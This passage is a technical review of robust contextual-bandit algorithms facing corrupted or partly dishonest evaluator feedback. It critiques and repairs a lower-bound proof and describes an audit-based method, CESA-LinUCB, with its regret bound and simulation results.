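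| Dann and colleagues | Any pool with one clearly best expert | (K ln N)/Δ + C |
| Wang and colleagues | Arms with random rewards, no experts | √(KT) + KC |
| Ye and colleagues | Rewards from a known class of functions | √T + C, times factors for the class |
| *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* | Linear rewards | d√T + dC |
| Di and Gu | Linear rewards, fixed set of arms | √(dT ln K) + dC |

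The first two rows hold only if the corrupter acts before the draw. If it acts afterwards, Di and Gu's method can still protect a pool of experts whose advice never changes. Each expert's expected loss is a linear function of its K advice probabilities, so these experts can serve as the method's fixed arms. With N experts as the arms and d = K, the regret is of order √(KT ln N) + KC. The first term matches Exp4's usual rate, but the bound doesn't extend to experts that respond to the context.

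### Evaluators who lie about some topics

The methods above need a limit on the total corruption. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study a case with no such limit. Several evaluators score each choice, and these scores are the only regular feedback. An evaluator might score arithmetic answers honestly but reward political answers for agreeing with the user. In some contexts, most evaluators may be dishonest.

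Unlike Exp4's experts, who recommend arms, evaluators supply the losses. If a site averages the evaluators' scores and gives the result to Exp4, the algorithm learns to choose the arms they rate best on average.

Ghasemi and Crowley claim that no algorithm can solve this problem from the scores alone. They describe two worlds with identical scores but opposite best actions. Any learner would behave the same way in both, so it would do badly in at least one. If a fraction μ of the T rounds have disputed contexts, and the best action in those contexts is better by Δ, the regret is at least ¼ΔμT.

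The printed proof doesn't establish this because it gives the dishonest evaluators the same scores in both worlds. With 20% honest evaluators and Δ = 0.2, the average scores for the two actions are as follows.

| World | Better action | Honest 20% | Dishonest 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Action 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Second | Action 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

In the second world, all the evaluators agree, and the supposedly dishonest ones are telling the truth. A learner can distinguish the worlds by checking whether the evaluators disagree.

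The paper's introduction gives a better argument, in which the two groups swap roles. In the second world, the 80% are honest and the 20% lie, so both groups can give the same scores as in the first. The argument works if the learner doesn't know how many evaluators are honest. If it knew that honest evaluators were a minority, it could do the opposite of what the majority prefers.

A small change makes the claim hold even when the learner knows the honest share. Suppose 20% of the evaluators favour action 1, another 20% favour action 2, and the remaining 60% give both actions a score of 0.5. Either of the first two groups could be the honest one. In both cases 20% are honest and the scores are identical, but the best action is different. The learner cannot tell the cases apart, so in one of them it loses at least ½Δ per disputed round. Records from other topics don't help if both groups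 are honest there.

### Occasional ground-truth checks

The learner therefore needs some information that the evaluators can't falsify. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) had already proposed this for ordinary bandits, letting the learner verify the true reward of its chosen arm a limited number of times. Without such checks, no algorithm can withstand an attacker with an unlimited budget.

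Ghasemi and Crowley's method, CESA-LinUCB, audits a fraction p of the rounds, chosen at random. Each audit reveals whether the action taken in that round was good. The method has three parts.

1. For each evaluator, it predicts from the context how likely the evaluator is to be reliable.
2. It estimates each action's reward by ridge regression, with each score weighted by the evaluator's predicted reliability, and chooses actions as LinUCB does.
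3. After an audit, it compares each evaluator's score with the result and updates the predictions of reliability.

They give a regret bound of order

√(T·D/p) + d√T + εT,

where D measures how complicated the boundary is between the contexts in which an evaluator is reliable and those in which it isn't. An evaluator counts as reliable if its bias is at most ε. Auditing 5% of rounds instead of all of them makes the first term about 4.5 times as large. The last term never becomes negligible. With ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1 per hundred rounds however long the run.

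The proof counts the loss in rounds where the method trusts a dishonest evaluator, but it ignores the later effect of the false scores from those rounds. These scores stay in the regression and can distort later estimates, so the true bound may be larger. The proof also assumes that an audit classifies each evaluator correctly more often than not. An evaluator that praises everything agrees with every audit that finds a good choice, so audits can expose it only when the method chooses badly.

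Two of the ten evaluators in the test were honest, five gave every action a score of about 1, and three were honest in half of the contexts and reversed the scores in the other half. If those three all reverse scores in the same contexts, the average score there is about 0.8 − 0.1r, where r is the true reward, so it ranks the actions backwards.

LinUCB's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and using the median score made it worse. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100. It learned to rely on the two honest evaluators and to use the three dishonest ones only in some contexts. Auditing fewer than about 1% of rounds wasn't enough, and auditing more than about 5% helped little more.

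The test was a simulation with a fixed mix of evaluators, and the method's linear model suited the problem. Ghasemi and Crowley also describe a baseline that learns only from the audits but don't discuss its results, so the test doesn't show how much the unaudited scores helped.

Exp4 can also learn from the audits alone if the site also divides each audited loss by the audit probability p. The same method works when a router scores only a random fraction of the answers. The loss estimates are correct on average whatever the evaluators or bots do, as long as they can't influence the audits or predict which rounds the site will check. For 10 stories, 100 rules and 5% audits, the regret bound is about 13,600 clicks over 100,000 visitors, or 14% of visits, and about 136,000 clicks over ten million visitors, or 1.4%.
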